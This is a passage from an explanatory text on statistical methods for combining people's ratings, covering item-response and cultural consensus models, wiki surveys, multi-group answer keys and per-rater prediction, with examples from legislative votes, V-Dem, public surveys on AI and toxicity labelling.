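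Gerrish and Blei fitted the standard model to votes in the US House of Representatives in 2009 and 2010. For 98% of the votes, the model gave the vote actually cast a probability above one half. That is impressive for a model that represents each person with a single number, but it was tested on the same votes used to fit it, and US lawmakers mostly vote with their party.

The model did worse for lawmakers who don't fit a single left-to-right ordering. It got 80.0% of Ron Paul's votes right and 83.3% of Baron Hill's. Paul, a Republican, consistently opposed foreign military engagements. Hill, a Democrat, supported gun rights and was wary of government-run health care. The model tends to place such people nearer the middle, although they may hold strong views that don't usually go together.

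Gerrish and Blei used the text of each bill to identify its subject and let a lawmaker's position vary by subject. On a bill to honour AmeriCorps, a national service programme, the standard model got 31 of 408 votes wrong and the adjusted model got one wrong. A consultation could do something similar for a tenant who sides with other tenants on rents and with homeowners on noise. But the model must then estimate more about each person, and most participants rate too few statements for that.

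Positions also depend on what people can vote on. Meisels, Huang and Tang (2026), in *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data*, point out that lawmakers vote only on proposals that reach the floor, while candidates can put almost any issue in their platforms. Measures from different sources agree well on who is a Democrat and who is a Republican, but earlier studies found that they agree only weakly on where people stand within each party. Likewise, a homeowner who looks moderate on twenty statements about rent might look extreme on twenty about parking.

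### Scores and the people who give them

Many surveys ask for a score instead of a yes or no. An ordinal item-response model handles scores by adding thresholds. It assumes that a rater perceives a value on a continuous scale, with some error, and reports whichever score the value falls into. Five scores need four thresholds. If z is the value being rated, the chance of giving score k is

P(score = k) = Φ(τ_k − βz) − Φ(τ_(k−1) − βz)

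Here τ_k is the threshold between scores k and k + 1, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The second term is 0 for the lowest score, and the first term is 1 for the highest. The number β measures how closely the rater's scores follow the value. For opinions about draft rules, a × position + d replaces βz.

Raters can also be lenient or severe overall, which the model can represent by shifting all of a rater's thresholds up or down by the same amount. Suppose the thresholds are −0.88, −0.31, 0.14 and 0.83, the value being rated is 1, and β is 1. A typical rater gives the top score 57% of the time. A severe rater whose thresholds are all 0.5 higher gives it 37% of the time.

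When several people rate the same facts, a constant gap between their scores is good evidence that some are more lenient than others. The gap is harder to interpret when they rate rules they will have to live under. Someone who gives every statement a 4 or 5 may have low standards or may like the draft, and if they like it, correcting for leniency would remove real support from the results.

People may also interpret individual points on the scale differently, which specialists call differential item functioning. *The V-Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for differences in how V-Dem's experts apply rating scales to cases. In testing and surveys more broadly, it also covers questions that work differently for different groups. Suppose nurses and administrators have similar positions on the rest of a draft, but 80% of nurses and 30% of administrators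 accept "inform patients promptly". The two groups may be reading "promptly" differently, so the drafters should replace it with a number of hours and ask again. If the gap remains, the groups probably disagree about the rule itself.

This check works only if most of the other statements mean the same thing to both groups. Otherwise the positions themselves are not comparable.

Anchoring vignettes are another way to find differences in how people use a scale. Everyone scores their own case and the same short description of an invented one. Suppose two tenants both score their landlord 3 out of 5 for fairness, but one scores an invented landlord 2 and the other scores the same invented landlord 4. The first tenant considers their real landlord fairer than the invented one, and the second considers theirs less fair. The method assumes that people understand the invented case in the same way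 and that each person judges it by the same standards as their own case.

### Expert ratings of democracy

The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) research project uses an ordinal model on a large scale. By early 2017, more than 3,000 experts had rated 165 variables describing aspects of democracy, across over 17,000 combinations of country and year. Almost every combination had at least five experts, most of whom lived in the country they rated.

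V-Dem assumes that each country has a true level of, say, freedom from political killings in a given year, so its model is closer to the reliability models than to ideal-point models. The unknown value z belongs to the country, and the thresholds and β belong to the expert. A low β reduces an expert's influence. Because β cannot be negative, the model gives almost no influence to an expert whose ratings consistently move in the opposite direction to everyone else's, but it doesn't reverse those ratings.

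Marquardt and Pemstein (2017), in *IRT models for expert-coded panel data*, tested how much it helps to model differences among experts. They used 1,048 experts' ratings of freedom from political killings, on a scale from 1 (systematic killings) to 5 (none). They fitted six models, which combined two assumptions about reliability (equal for all experts or different for each) with three about how experts use the scale (all alike, differing in general leniency or severity, or with separate thresholds for each expert).

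Experts often agreed about when things got better or worse but disagreed about the score. In many years, a 95% confidence interval around the mean score for Turkey or Russia covered the entire scale. The models that estimated each expert's reliability gave much narrower ranges. They also greatly reduced the influence of one expert on Russia who had rated Stalin's time as the period with the greatest freedom from political killings.

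A similar case in Canada is harder to judge. One expert reported occasional political killings until the 1960s, while all the others reported none since 1900. Marquardt and Pemstein take this as evidence that experts differ in reliability, but the one expert could have known or counted something the others did not. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Marquardt and Pemstein acknowledge that the model can mistake a consistent difference in viewpoint for random error.

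Because nobody knows the true values, they also ran simulations. They treated the experts' normalised average ratings as the truth and kept the real pattern of who rated which country and year. They then generated artificial ratings under 21 conditions, combining three levels of variation in reliability with seven patterns of scale use, and repeated the exercise three times. At the highest level of variation, roughly one expert in six tended to give lower ratings when the true value was higher.

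Most of the models did about as well as the mean when experts varied little or moderately in reliability. When reliability varied a lot, the model that gave each expert their own reliability and thresholds was consistently more accurate than the mean. But if experts also differed greatly in leniency, a simpler adjustment for leniency worked better than separate thresholds. In the journal version, *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data*, Marquardt and Pemstein (2018) recommend that producers of such datasets adopt item-response models.

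The models can compare countries only if some experts rate more than one. V-Dem therefore asks many experts to rate a second country, or several countries for a single year, a practice it calls bridging. A consultation needs similar overlap, so homeowners and tenants, for example, should rate some of the same statements. If each group rates a separate set, a model can put their ratings on the same scale only by making strong assumptions.

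### Means, medians and two camps

A median is much simpler than any of these models. Lindstädt, Proksch and Slapin (2018), in *When Experts Disagree*, argue that it is also better than a mean for expert ratings, because errors at the ends of a scale can go in only one direction. If a political party really belongs at 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, experts can only be wrong by placing it too low. If five experts give it 10, 10, 10, 9 and 4, the mean is 8.6 and the median is 10.

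One simulation used 100 political parties with positions spread evenly between 0 and 10. Groups of 5, 10, 15 or 20 experts rated every party, with random errors and differences in how they used the scale. The simulation ran 1,000 times and compared the true positions with the mean, the median and the mode (the most common rating). The mean was consistently biased, and adding experts made it more stable without removing the bias. The median matched the true positions almost perfectly. The mode was most accurate with 15 experts.

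In real data from a survey of experts on European political parties, replacing the mean with the median or mode changed the order of at least two parties in 20% to 50% of countries, depending on the year and topic. Lindstädt and colleagues also repeated a study of whether voters notice when parties change their views on European integration. The estimated effect was 0.263 with the mean, 0.150 with the median and 0.107 with the mode, and the last two estimates were not statistically significant.

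*Estimating Latent Traits from Expert Surveys* (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2018) simulated ratings under several assumptions and found that the median did poorly under most of them. The mean did about as well as the better item-response models when experts differed little in reliability and scale use, but the models did better when those differences were large. A mean is therefore a reasonable choice for similar raters who understand the scale the same way, but not for a mixed group.

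Neither summary works well when raters form two camps. Experts' economic ratings of the Front National, a French far-right party, covered almost the whole left-right scale. Most ratings lay near 2 to 3 or 8 to 10, but the mean placed the party on the centre-right, where few experts had put it. Lindstädt and colleagues explain that such a split can arise when some experts see a populist party's policies as right-wing, while others see them as left-wing because they include subsidies and state intervention.

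They also simulated this kind of split, and the median and mode did better than the mean. But they counted the majority's view as the truth, while admitting that neither view was wrong. That convention is reasonable for placing a party on a chart, but applying it to a draft rule would assume an answer to the question the drafters are trying to decide.

### New York's sustainability plan

In 2010, the New York City Mayor's Office used the website All Our Ideas to gather residents' ideas for updating PlaNYC 2030, the city's sustainability plan. The site runs what Salganik and Levy (2012), in *Wiki surveys*, call wiki surveys. Each visitor saw two ideas, chose the better one for "creating a greener, greater New York City", and could continue with new pairs for as long as they liked. Visitors could also submit ideas for others to vote on, once the Mayor's Office had approved them.

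The survey began with 25 ideas from the Mayor's Office. Over about four months, 1,436 respondents gave 31,893 responses and submitted 464 ideas, of which the office approved 244. Respondents wrote eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas. On average, their ideas scored lower than the office's, but there were many more of them and their scores varied more, so they made up most of the top and bottom of the ranking.

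The top idea was to protect drinking water by banning fracking (a method of drilling for gas and oil) in the city's watershed. The office would have written only "protect the watershed". Another high-scoring idea was to let ships in port plug into the electricity grid. Staff thought they might have missed it because it involved both energy and freight, which they handled separately. These examples are good reasons to let stakeholders propose statements as well as rate them.

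Salganik and Levy's model estimates how much each respondent values each idea. The chance that a respondent prefers idea 1 to idea 2 is Φ(value of idea 1 − value of idea 2). Most people see only a small share of the ideas, so the model assumes that respondents' values for each idea follow a bell curve around that idea's average. When someone hasn't voted on an idea, the model fills in the missing value from that curve.

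For New York, the model estimated about 375,000 values, one for each of 1,397 respondents on each of 269 ideas, from 26,604 usable votes. About 90% of the values concerned an idea that the respondent had never voted on. The results barely changed when Salganik and Levy halved or doubled the assumed width of the bell curve, but that doesn't show that a bell curve was the right shape.

Salganik and Levy illustrate the danger with an invented example. Suppose all vegans love bicycles, everyone else hates them, and vegans cast more votes. Most of the votes on an idea for more bike racks then come from vegans, so the model predicts that people who never saw the idea probably like it. Salganik and Levy suggest adding information about respondents to the model, which is also the remedy in the case of the tenant who left early.

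Each idea's final score is its estimated chance of beating a randomly chosen idea for a randomly chosen respondent, multiplied by 100. This average discards the disagreement estimated by the model. An idea that wins 90% of its comparisons among half the respondents and 10% among the other half scores 50, the same as an idea that everybody finds average. To see whether an idea divides people, drafters need the estimates for individual respondents.

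The website calculated a much simpler score: (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2) × 100. An idea with 30 wins and 10 losses scores 74, and a new idea starts at 50. The simple score took almost no time to calculate, while the full model took about 36 hours. The two scores had a correlation of about 0.95 in both New York's survey and an education survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

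The simple score may be enough if only a ranking is needed. The model corrects two of its weaknesses, which are that someone who votes 100 times has 100 times the influence of someone who votes once, and that beating a popular idea counts no more than beating an unpopular one. The two scores can also correlate highly across hundreds of ideas and still order the top ideas differently. Neither score corrects for who took part, and the respondents were not a random sample of New Yorkers.

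Comparing ideas in pairs makes people set priorities, which helps when a city can't afford everything. But it doesn't show whether they would accept either idea. If every respondent came to like all the ideas equally less, none of their choices would change. A governing document can include many rules, so its drafters also need to ask about each statement separately.

### Americans' priorities for AI

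In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to influence technology, ran a consultation on AI risks through All Our Ideas. The project's *AI Risk Prioritization* reports that 1,000 Americans, chosen to match the country's demographics, took part over two weeks. They submitted and ranked short statements about what they wanted to ensure so that AI would be safe for the public. OpenAI had agreed to join a roundtable afterwards and to consider and respond to the results.

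The top-ranked statement was about avoiding too much reliance on AI systems that people, including researchers, don't fully understand. By category, statements about oversight, understanding and governance ranked highest, and worries about overbearing regulation ranked lowest. Misuse was the highest-ranked category of risk but ranked below good governance. Six participants then talked to OpenAI about their concerns, including that people who rely on AI might lose some of their ability to think critically.

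A sample that matches the population improves on New York's volunteers. However, the Collective Intelligence Project concludes that people "categorically reject" a lightly governed approach to AI, which a ranking can't establish. A worry can come last because people reject it or because they think everything else is more urgent. To tell these apart, the organisers would need to ask participants whether they accept each statement. They would also need to compare the answers across groups, since a ranking for all 1,000 people can hide divisions among them.

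## Models that allow several shared answers

An item-response model places homeowners and tenants at different points on one scale, whereas cultural consensus theory estimates the list of answers that a group shares. Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced the theory in *Culture as Consensus* (1986) for researchers who study a community without knowing its beliefs in advance. Such a researcher might ask thirty villagers whether each of forty illnesses is contagious. Using only how often the villagers agree with one another, the method estimates their shared answer key while grading each villager against it.

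### Agreement as evidence of knowledge

In the original true/false model, a person either knows the community's answer to a question or guesses as if tossing a coin. Competence, written D, is the share of answers that a person knows. Two people both know an answer with probability D1·D2, and then they match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they match half the time. The expected share of matching answers is therefore

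M = D1·D2 + (1 − D1·D2)/2

If Ana's competence is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.5, the product is 0.4, so they should match on 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 70% of the questions.

A researcher has to work out the competences from the matches. Rearranging the formula gives D1·D2 = 2M − 1. One pair of people gives only the product of their competences, but three people are enough to find each person's. Suppose Ana and Ben match on 70% of the questions, Ana and Cleo on 74%, and Ben and Cleo on 65%. The three products are 0.40, 0.48 and 0.30. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is Ana's competence squared, so hers is 0.8. The same steps give 0.5 for Ben and 0.6 for Cleo. Real matches vary by chance, so software finds the competences that best fit all the pairs.

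Ana gives the community's answer 90% of the time, because she knows 80% of the answers and guesses half of the rest correctly. Ben gives it 75% of the time. Under the same log-odds weighting that a reliability model uses, her vote has a weight of 2.20 and his has 1.10. Small samples are enough when people share an answer key. If their average competence is 0.5, 29 people can settle 95% of the questions at a confidence level of 99.9%.

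The arithmetic is close to that of Dawid and Skene's model and MACE, but the "true" answer here is whatever the community believes, even if it is medically wrong. The theory also includes a test of whether a shared answer exists.

### Testing for a single answer key

The original model assumes that people answer independently, that the questions cover one topic and are about equally hard, and that everyone shares one answer key. To test the last assumption, analysts build a table with a row and a column for each person and put 2M − 1 in each cell. If there is one key, each cell is the product of two people's competences, so a single list of competences reproduces the whole table. The first eigenvalue measures how much of the table the best such list explains, and the second measures how much the next best list adds. By the usual rule of thumb, one key fits if the first eigenvalue is at least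 three times the second and all the competences are positive. Later work suggests a higher ratio, perhaps 5 to 1.

The ten stakeholders fail both checks. The ratio is about 1.8 to 1 (counting each person as agreeing fully with themselves), and all three members of the smaller group have negative competences. Three statements are too few for a serious test, but a negative competence is still a sign that the person is using a different answer key, because knowledge cannot fall below zero. The reliability model gave the same three people negative weights.

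However, the test can miss a minority that differs on only a few statements. Suppose 70% of raters are homeowners and 30% are tenants, everyone knows their own group's key equally well, and the two keys differ on ten statements out of 100. The ratio is then about 11 to 1 and every competence is positive. An analyst would conclude that one key fits and mistake the tenants' shared view on those ten statements for gaps in their knowledge. The ratio drops below 5 to 1 only when the keys differ on about a fifth of the statements, and below 3 to 1 at about a third. Drafters who know which group each rater belongs to should compare the groups statement by statement even if the data pass the test.

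If the test fails, the original theory gives no combined answer, whereas a majority vote always gives one. The analyst can then check whether the questions mix several topics, test each known group separately, or fit a model with more than one answer key.

### Models with more than one key

*Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) sets out a Bayesian model of this kind for scores. Each person belongs to one group, and each group has its own answer key. A person's private judgement of an item is the key's value for that item plus a random error, whose typical size is the item's difficulty divided by the person's competence. As in the ordinal models, people can use the scale differently, so two people with the same key can give different scores.

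Gürkan and Suchow use a Dirichlet-process prior, so the analyst doesn't have to fix the number of groups beforehand. The prior works as if people arrived one at a time. After n people have arrived, the next person joins an existing group with a probability proportional to its size, or starts a new group with probability α / (n + α), where α is a parameter of the prior. Once the model is fitted to the answers, people who answer alike tend to end up in the same group.

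But this prior still favours some numbers of groups over others. For 2,105 people and an α of 1, it implies about eight groups on average before anyone has answered a question. The average is about five with an α of 0.5 and about fourteen with an α of 2.

### American views of AI in 2021

Gürkan and Suchow (2024) provide the clearest application to AI governance in *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*. They analysed the answers of 2,105 US adults to 62 items in an online survey that the polling company Morning Consult ran from 8 to 10 September 2021. The items asked how concerned people were about harms from AI, how likely they thought its benefits were, how responsible various uses were, how well regulated AI was, whom they trusted to set standards, and how far AI had contributed to problems such as political polarisation. Answers ran from 1 (most negative) to 4 (most positive).

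The model sorted the respondents into four groups of 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 people. The largest group is 57.8% of the sample by these counts, although the paper gives 55.3%. The table shows each group's shared answer, from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive), for the most divisive item in five of the six questions. The other question had only one item.

| Item | Group of 1,217 | Group of 504 | Group of 218 | Group of 166 |
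|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about less personal interaction | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Likelihood of smarter technology | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| Automating manufacturing jobs | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| Trust in colleges and universities | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| AI's role in threats to democracy | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The groups disagreed most about manufacturing automation and least about a lack of transparency in AI decisions, which strongly concerned every group except the smallest. Age, gender and location explained little about who belonged to which group.

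The survey predates ChatGPT by more than a year, so it is now more useful as a test of the method than as a measure of current opinion. One reason to doubt that the method worked is that the four groups come in the same order on all five items. The group of 218 is always the most negative, followed by the groups of 1,217, 504 and 166. We would expect this if people were spread along a single line from pessimism to optimism and the model had cut the line into four pieces. An item-response model could describe such people with one number each. But Gürkan and Suchow report that the group of 504 worries about AI's harms and also considers it well regulated, a combination that a single line may not capture.

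The shared answers of the two smallest groups are also suspiciously extreme, close to 0 or close to 1 on every item in the table. These groups may be committed pessimists and optimists, or they may include people who clicked the same end of the scale on every item to finish the survey. Items with reversed wording would help distinguish these two explanations.

### How many groups are there?

A Dirichlet-process prior can give the wrong number of groups however much data there is. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) shows this for data that all come from one bell curve, where the right answer is one group. As the data grow, the model's probability of one group goes to 0. Part of the reason is that the prior allows tiny extra groups. Splitting off any particular person becomes less likely as the sample grows, but there are more people to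 split off, and the two effects cancel out. Miller and Harrison recommend putting a prior directly on the number of groups.

The effect also appears in simulations reported in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022). On 50 artificial datasets of 10,000 points with four true groups, the Dirichlet-process model tended to find too many groups and to add small ones. According to *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022), processing the results afterwards can correct this. That paper also describes a problem that Miller and Harrison's remedy doesn't solve. Even with a prior on the number of groups, the estimated number keeps growing with the data if the answers within each group don't have the shape the model assumes.

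The smallest group in the AI survey has 166 people, so it isn't one of the tiny groups that Miller and Harrison describe. The model's assumption of a bell curve is a bigger concern, because respondents could choose only four values and the poor fit may have produced extra groups.

Gürkan and Suchow's earlier tests suggest that the count depends heavily on such details. They used a version of the model that also takes in neural-network descriptions of the items, and fitted it to 40 datasets of judgements about jokes, leaders, foods, risks and computer-generated faces. Allowing several keys raised the average share of variation explained from 0.33 to 0.41, and one key was never the best fit. But the model also found five groups for judgements of hair colour and seven for whether a face had long hair. People may draw the line for "long" in different places, but it seems unlikely that they form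 seven distinct cultures on the question.

The paper also tests the model by removing one part at a time and refitting it to ratings of how effective leaders were. The full model produced six groups (seven, in another of the paper's tables). It produced only one group without individual differences in how widely people spread their scores, and ten without differences in competence. The full model predicted best, which is a reason to prefer it, but the number of groups depends on the model's assumptions as well as on the raters.

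A single answer key can't explain all the patterns in the data, but the number of keys the model needs, and so the number of groups, depends on what else it allows to vary. Before relying on a particular number, drafters should ask for the analysis to be repeated with other priors and on random halves of the statements. If the same people keep being grouped together, the groups are probably real enough to use.

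### One answer for each known group

Analysts can avoid the question of how many groups there are by assigning raters to groups in advance. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends MACE in this way and estimates a separate answer to each item for every group. In the model, a rater who isn't guessing always gives their group's answer.

In the running example, the homeowners' key is accept, accept, reject, and the tenants' key is reject, accept, accept. The tenants' rejection of A no longer counts against their reliability, and B is the only statement that both keys accept. However, the model can explain the one tenant's rejection of B only as a guess. It treats dissenters within a group the same way a model with one key treats a whole group that dissents.

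Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on artificial data with 150 raters, 80% of them in a majority group, and 500 items with five ratings each. They varied how often the groups truly disagreed and how often raters answered at random. Majority voting, Dawid and Skene's model and MACE all recovered the majority's answers well, but did worse on the minority's answers as disagreement became more common. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' answers. Its estimates of raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. These results are encouraging, but the artificial raters behaved exactly as NUTMEG assumes, with one true opinion per group and random errors around it.

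Recovering a small group's answers takes many more ratings per item. Five ratings per item recovered 92% of a group's answers when the group made up 30% of the raters, but even 15 did not match that when it made up 10%. Much of the difference arises because random assignment often misses the smaller group. With five raters per item, the chance of including nobody from the group is 17% for the larger group and 59% for the smaller one. Drafters can avoid most of this problem by assigning every statement to a minimum number of people from each group.

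NUTMEG can also estimate an answer for a group that hasn't rated an item, using items on which the other groups gave the same answers. Suppose homeowners accept a new statement, D, that no tenant has seen. Homeowners also accepted A and B, but tenants accepted only one of them, so the estimated odds that tenants would accept D are about even. That reflects how little is known here, but with more statements the estimate could strongly favour one answer even though no tenant had read D. For a governing document, it is better to leave the tenants' answer blank and ask some of them.

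On real data, the benefit depended on the task. Ivey and colleagues used the labels to train AI classifiers to predict how each demographic group would judge a text. For politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels matched the groups' answers better than those trained on majority votes, on MACE's labels or on every individual answer. For offensiveness, the classifiers did not differ significantly. The researchers think people disagreed about offensiveness for reasons unrelated to their demographic group, such as different views on whether a kind remark containing a swear word is offensive.

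Xu and Jurgens draw a similar lesson from the wider literature: membership of a group doesn't reliably predict how an individual will rate something. In the AI survey, for example, separate answers for men and women or for different age groups would largely have missed the survey's four groups, if those groups are real. Using known groups makes sense when a rule affects them differently, as a rule on rents affects tenants and homeowners, but it makes less sense when the analyst chooses age or gender simply because the survey recorded it.

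### Grouping raters by agreement

A third approach groups people by their answers without estimating a full statistical model. Polis, an online consultation platform, does something like this with participants' votes. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-step method. It first measures how often each pair of raters agrees on the items both have rated, corrected for chance. It then treats low agreement as distance and sorts the raters into a fixed number of clusters, usually three. Finally, it takes a majority vote within each cluster, so each item has up to three answers instead of one.

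Belay and colleagues used 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. Twenty-five had nothing to cluster, mostly because the same few people had rated every item. For the other 15, they trained one AI classifier per cluster and let the classifiers vote. The combined vote did better than a single classifier trained on majority-vote labels for 11 datasets and worse for four, though the paper gives two different scores for one of those four.

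The size of the improvement is hard to interpret. In the three datasets with the largest gains, the majority-vote classifier scored almost exactly as it would have by giving every text the most common label. In Mozambican Portuguese, for example, it scored 26.5 out of 100, while the clusters scored 56.3. Those classifiers probably failed to train, which would make the comparison unfair to majority voting.

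A more basic limitation is that Belay and colleagues scored every method against the majority vote. Their experiment therefore shows that clustering can help predict what most raters will say. They did not test whether the clusters represent minorities better, which a drafter would want to know.

Clusters also depend on which statements people rate. In the running example, one homeowner accepts all three statements. On average, this person agrees with the other homeowners on 56% of answers, and with the tenants on the same share. Adding a fourth statement would determine which cluster the person joins, and therefore which majority vote includes their answers.

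### Does "competence" apply to values?

Competence has a clear meaning when the question is about what a group believes. For example, "Do tenants here consider 30 days' notice fair?" has an answer, and some people know it better than others. A landlord who deals with tenants every day might know the answer very well and still think the tenants are wrong.

The question "Should landlords give 60 days' notice?" is about the rater's own view. A tenant with low competence on questions like this is only an unusual tenant, perhaps one who needs more time to move because of a disability. Weighting answers by competence would therefore favour the typical members of each group. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe what most tenants think, but the unusual tenant may be the most useful person in the survey if the aim is to find out whom a rule would harm.

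Gürkan and Suchow excluded entirely subjective topics from their 2023 tests, but the AI survey asked people how concerned they were and whom they trusted, which are personal attitudes. Gürkan and Suchow describe some items as hard for a group to assess accurately. For the two largest groups, one such item was AI's role in the loss of trust in elections. A safer reading is that members of those groups disagreed most about it.

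McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, point out that consensus models identify the shared answer, so they can't help when a question has a correct answer and most people get it wrong. Their method also asks each person to predict how others will answer. For a yes-or-no question, a simple version picks the answer that turns out to be more popular than people predicted. Suppose the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg may expect most others to say "yes", so "no" can be more popular than predicted even if most people answer "yes". Drafters could use this method for the factual claims behind a rule, but not for the rule itself.

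### Using several answer keys in a draft

The simplest way to use four answer keys would be to adopt the largest group's key. In the AI survey, 57.8% of respondents would then decide every item, which is close to a majority vote but harder to explain to respondents in the other groups.

If each key gets one vote, which seems fairer, the result depends on how many groups the model finds. With one key for homeowners and one for tenants, statement A ties one to one. If the model then splits the homeowners into those who accept B and those who reject it, both groups still accept A, so it passes two to one even though nobody has changed their mind. A group that understood the method could also coordinate its answers to try to get itself split. Gürkan and Suchow say it is an open question how well their model resists manipulation.

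The keys are more useful for deciding what to do next with each statement. If a statement is acceptable under every key, as B is, it is a good candidate for adoption, particularly if that remains true when the analyst allows more or fewer groups. If the keys differ, the drafters can ask people from each group for their reasons and find out whether new wording, an exception or a narrower rule would satisfy both groups. Sometimes nothing will, and the drafters then have to choose between the groups and explain their choice.

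They also need to check what the shared answer was about. Three of the four groups in the AI survey, making up 92% of respondents, were strongly concerned about a lack of transparency. That is a good reason to draft a transparency rule, but the survey had no question about whether people would accept any particular one.

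## Predicting each rater's answer and choosing whom to count

Models with several answer keys estimate the answers a group shares. Another approach predicts how each rater would answer, including on statements the rater has never seen, and combines the predictions afterwards. Someone must then state whose predicted answers count, and in what proportion. A majority vote also depends on such a choice, but nobody states it, because the result depends on who happened to rate the statement.

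Drafters could use such predictions to fill in missing ratings and to estimate how raters would react to new wording, since existing ratings apply only to the version that was rated. Nearly all the research so far concerns online comments and chatbot conversations, so it is safer to apply its methods to draft rules than its numerical results.

### One output for each rater

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran trained a neural network to predict each rater's label separately. The first part of the network, which all raters share, is BERT, a language model that turns a text into 768 numbers. Each rater also has a small output layer that turns those numbers into the probability that this rater would call the text hateful. Training uses only the labels the raters gave. Training on one rater's label adjusts both that rater's output layer and the shared part, so each rater's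 labels help the network predict the other raters' labels.

Training on majority votes can give a model contradictory labels even when every rater is consistent, a problem this design avoids. Suppose two posts contain the same phrase, and one goes to three raters who mostly find it offensive while the other goes to three who mostly don't. The majority vote would label the first post offensive and the second inoffensive.

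The main test used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, labelled by 18 raters, with at least three per post. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls if a system misses hateful posts or flags harmless ones. A network trained on majority votes scored 57.3 at predicting the majority label. Predicting each of the 18 raters' answers and then taking the majority scored 59.5. Using an entirely separate network for each rater scored only 53.5, probably because some raters had labelled too few posts to train a network.

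The gain is small, but the predicted answers also indicate how contested a post is. The researchers multiplied the predicted share of raters who would call a post hateful by the share who wouldn't, which gives a score of 0 for unanimity and 0.25 for an even split. The score averaged 0.049 for posts where the network got the majority label right and 0.170 for posts where it got the label wrong. A moderation team could therefore send posts with high scores to a person.

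Results were weaker on a second dataset, in which 82 raters had labelled emotions in Reddit comments. Separate outputs beat the majority-vote network on only two of six emotions. After the researchers dropped the 29 raters with the fewest training labels, each of whom had supplied fewer than 1,000, separate outputs did better on four of six, though the ranges of scores still overlapped. Almost everyone in a public consultation would supply far fewer than 1,000 labels.

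### Predictions from what raters report about themselves

A network with one output per rater also can't predict a new rater's answers. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) instead used what raters report about themselves. Their network's input is a short description of the rater in plain English, followed by the comment. The description can include demographics, such as age, race and education, and survey answers about the rater's online life, such as whether they think toxic posts are a problem. The data came from 17,280 Americans, most of whom scored about 20 comments each on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 4 (very offensive).

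| Information given to the network | Average error in predicting one person's score |
|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.88 |
| Comment and demographics | 0.79 |
| Comment and survey answers | 0.79 |
| Comment, demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

Single demographic facts were almost useless. Networks given only a rater's gender or political leaning had an error of about 1.0, worse than the network given no rater information. The best single item was the rater's opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem, which gave an error of 0.87. Combining that opinion with race and social media use worked as well as using the full set of demographics. A consultation could therefore ask a few questions close to its subject and leave out intrusive ones, such as those about sexual orientation.

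Fleisig and colleagues wanted to predict how the people a comment attacks would rate it, since they bear the harm and often understand it best. A second network predicts which group the comment targets, and the system then looks up the predicted scores of raters in that group. On 100 comments the researchers checked by hand, the predicted group was exactly right for 58% and at least partly right for 81%. The error in predicting the average score of raters in the targeted group fell from 0.76 to 0.59.

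The equivalent for a rule on evictions would be to look up tenants' predicted answers. But the rule would also affect landlords, and the researchers caution that their method may struggle with texts that set one group against another, as many draft rules do.

### Choosing a panel

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built software that makes the user choose whose answers count. The user fills the seats of a panel, usually twelve, by describing who should sit in each one, for example six women and six men, or four Black raters and eight of any race. The software then works as follows:

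1. It predicts how each rater in the dataset would score a new comment.
2. It draws a panel at random from the raters who fit the description and averages their predicted scores.
3. It repeats the draw, 100 times in the study, and reports the median panel's verdict, along with how often the panels disagreed.

It can also find the smallest change to the panel's make-up that would reverse the verdict.

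The study used the same 17,280 raters. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction per comment for everybody, had an average error of 0.90 on individual scores. Adding the raters' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding each rater's identity, so that the model could learn from that person's other scores, reduced it to 0.61. The standard classifier did much worse for Black raters (1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83), and the full model nearly closed that gap (0.65 and 0.62).

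An error of 0.61 is still large on a scale where one point separates "not toxic" from "slightly toxic". Averaging the predictions for a panel reduces the error, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. For panels of ten real raters, the error in the average score was 0.27. But averaging doesn't remove an error that the model makes about everyone in a group, and giving that group more seats increases the error's weight.

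Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design a panel, and could analyse 16 of the designs. The raters behind the dataset were 74% White. The moderators' panels had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. On average, their verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments, mostly the more contested ones. Some of those differences probably come from the model rather than the panel, since the two systems also predict in different ways. Comparing each panel with one that matched the dataset's make-up would have separated the two causes.

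Picking raters at random can also change many labels. Mitchell Gordon, the lead author, told VentureBeat that when his team simulated re-collecting a popular toxicity dataset with different random raters, "something like 40%" of the labels flipped. That is plausible for contested comments. If 60% of all raters consider a comment toxic, two random panels of five will reach different majority verdicts about 43% of the time.

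An average of 40% over a whole dataset is surprisingly high. In the data used for *Jury Learning*, two raters disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether a comment was toxic, and the majority of a random panel of five can't flip more often than a single random rater's answer. The remark may refer to another dataset or be a loose estimate.

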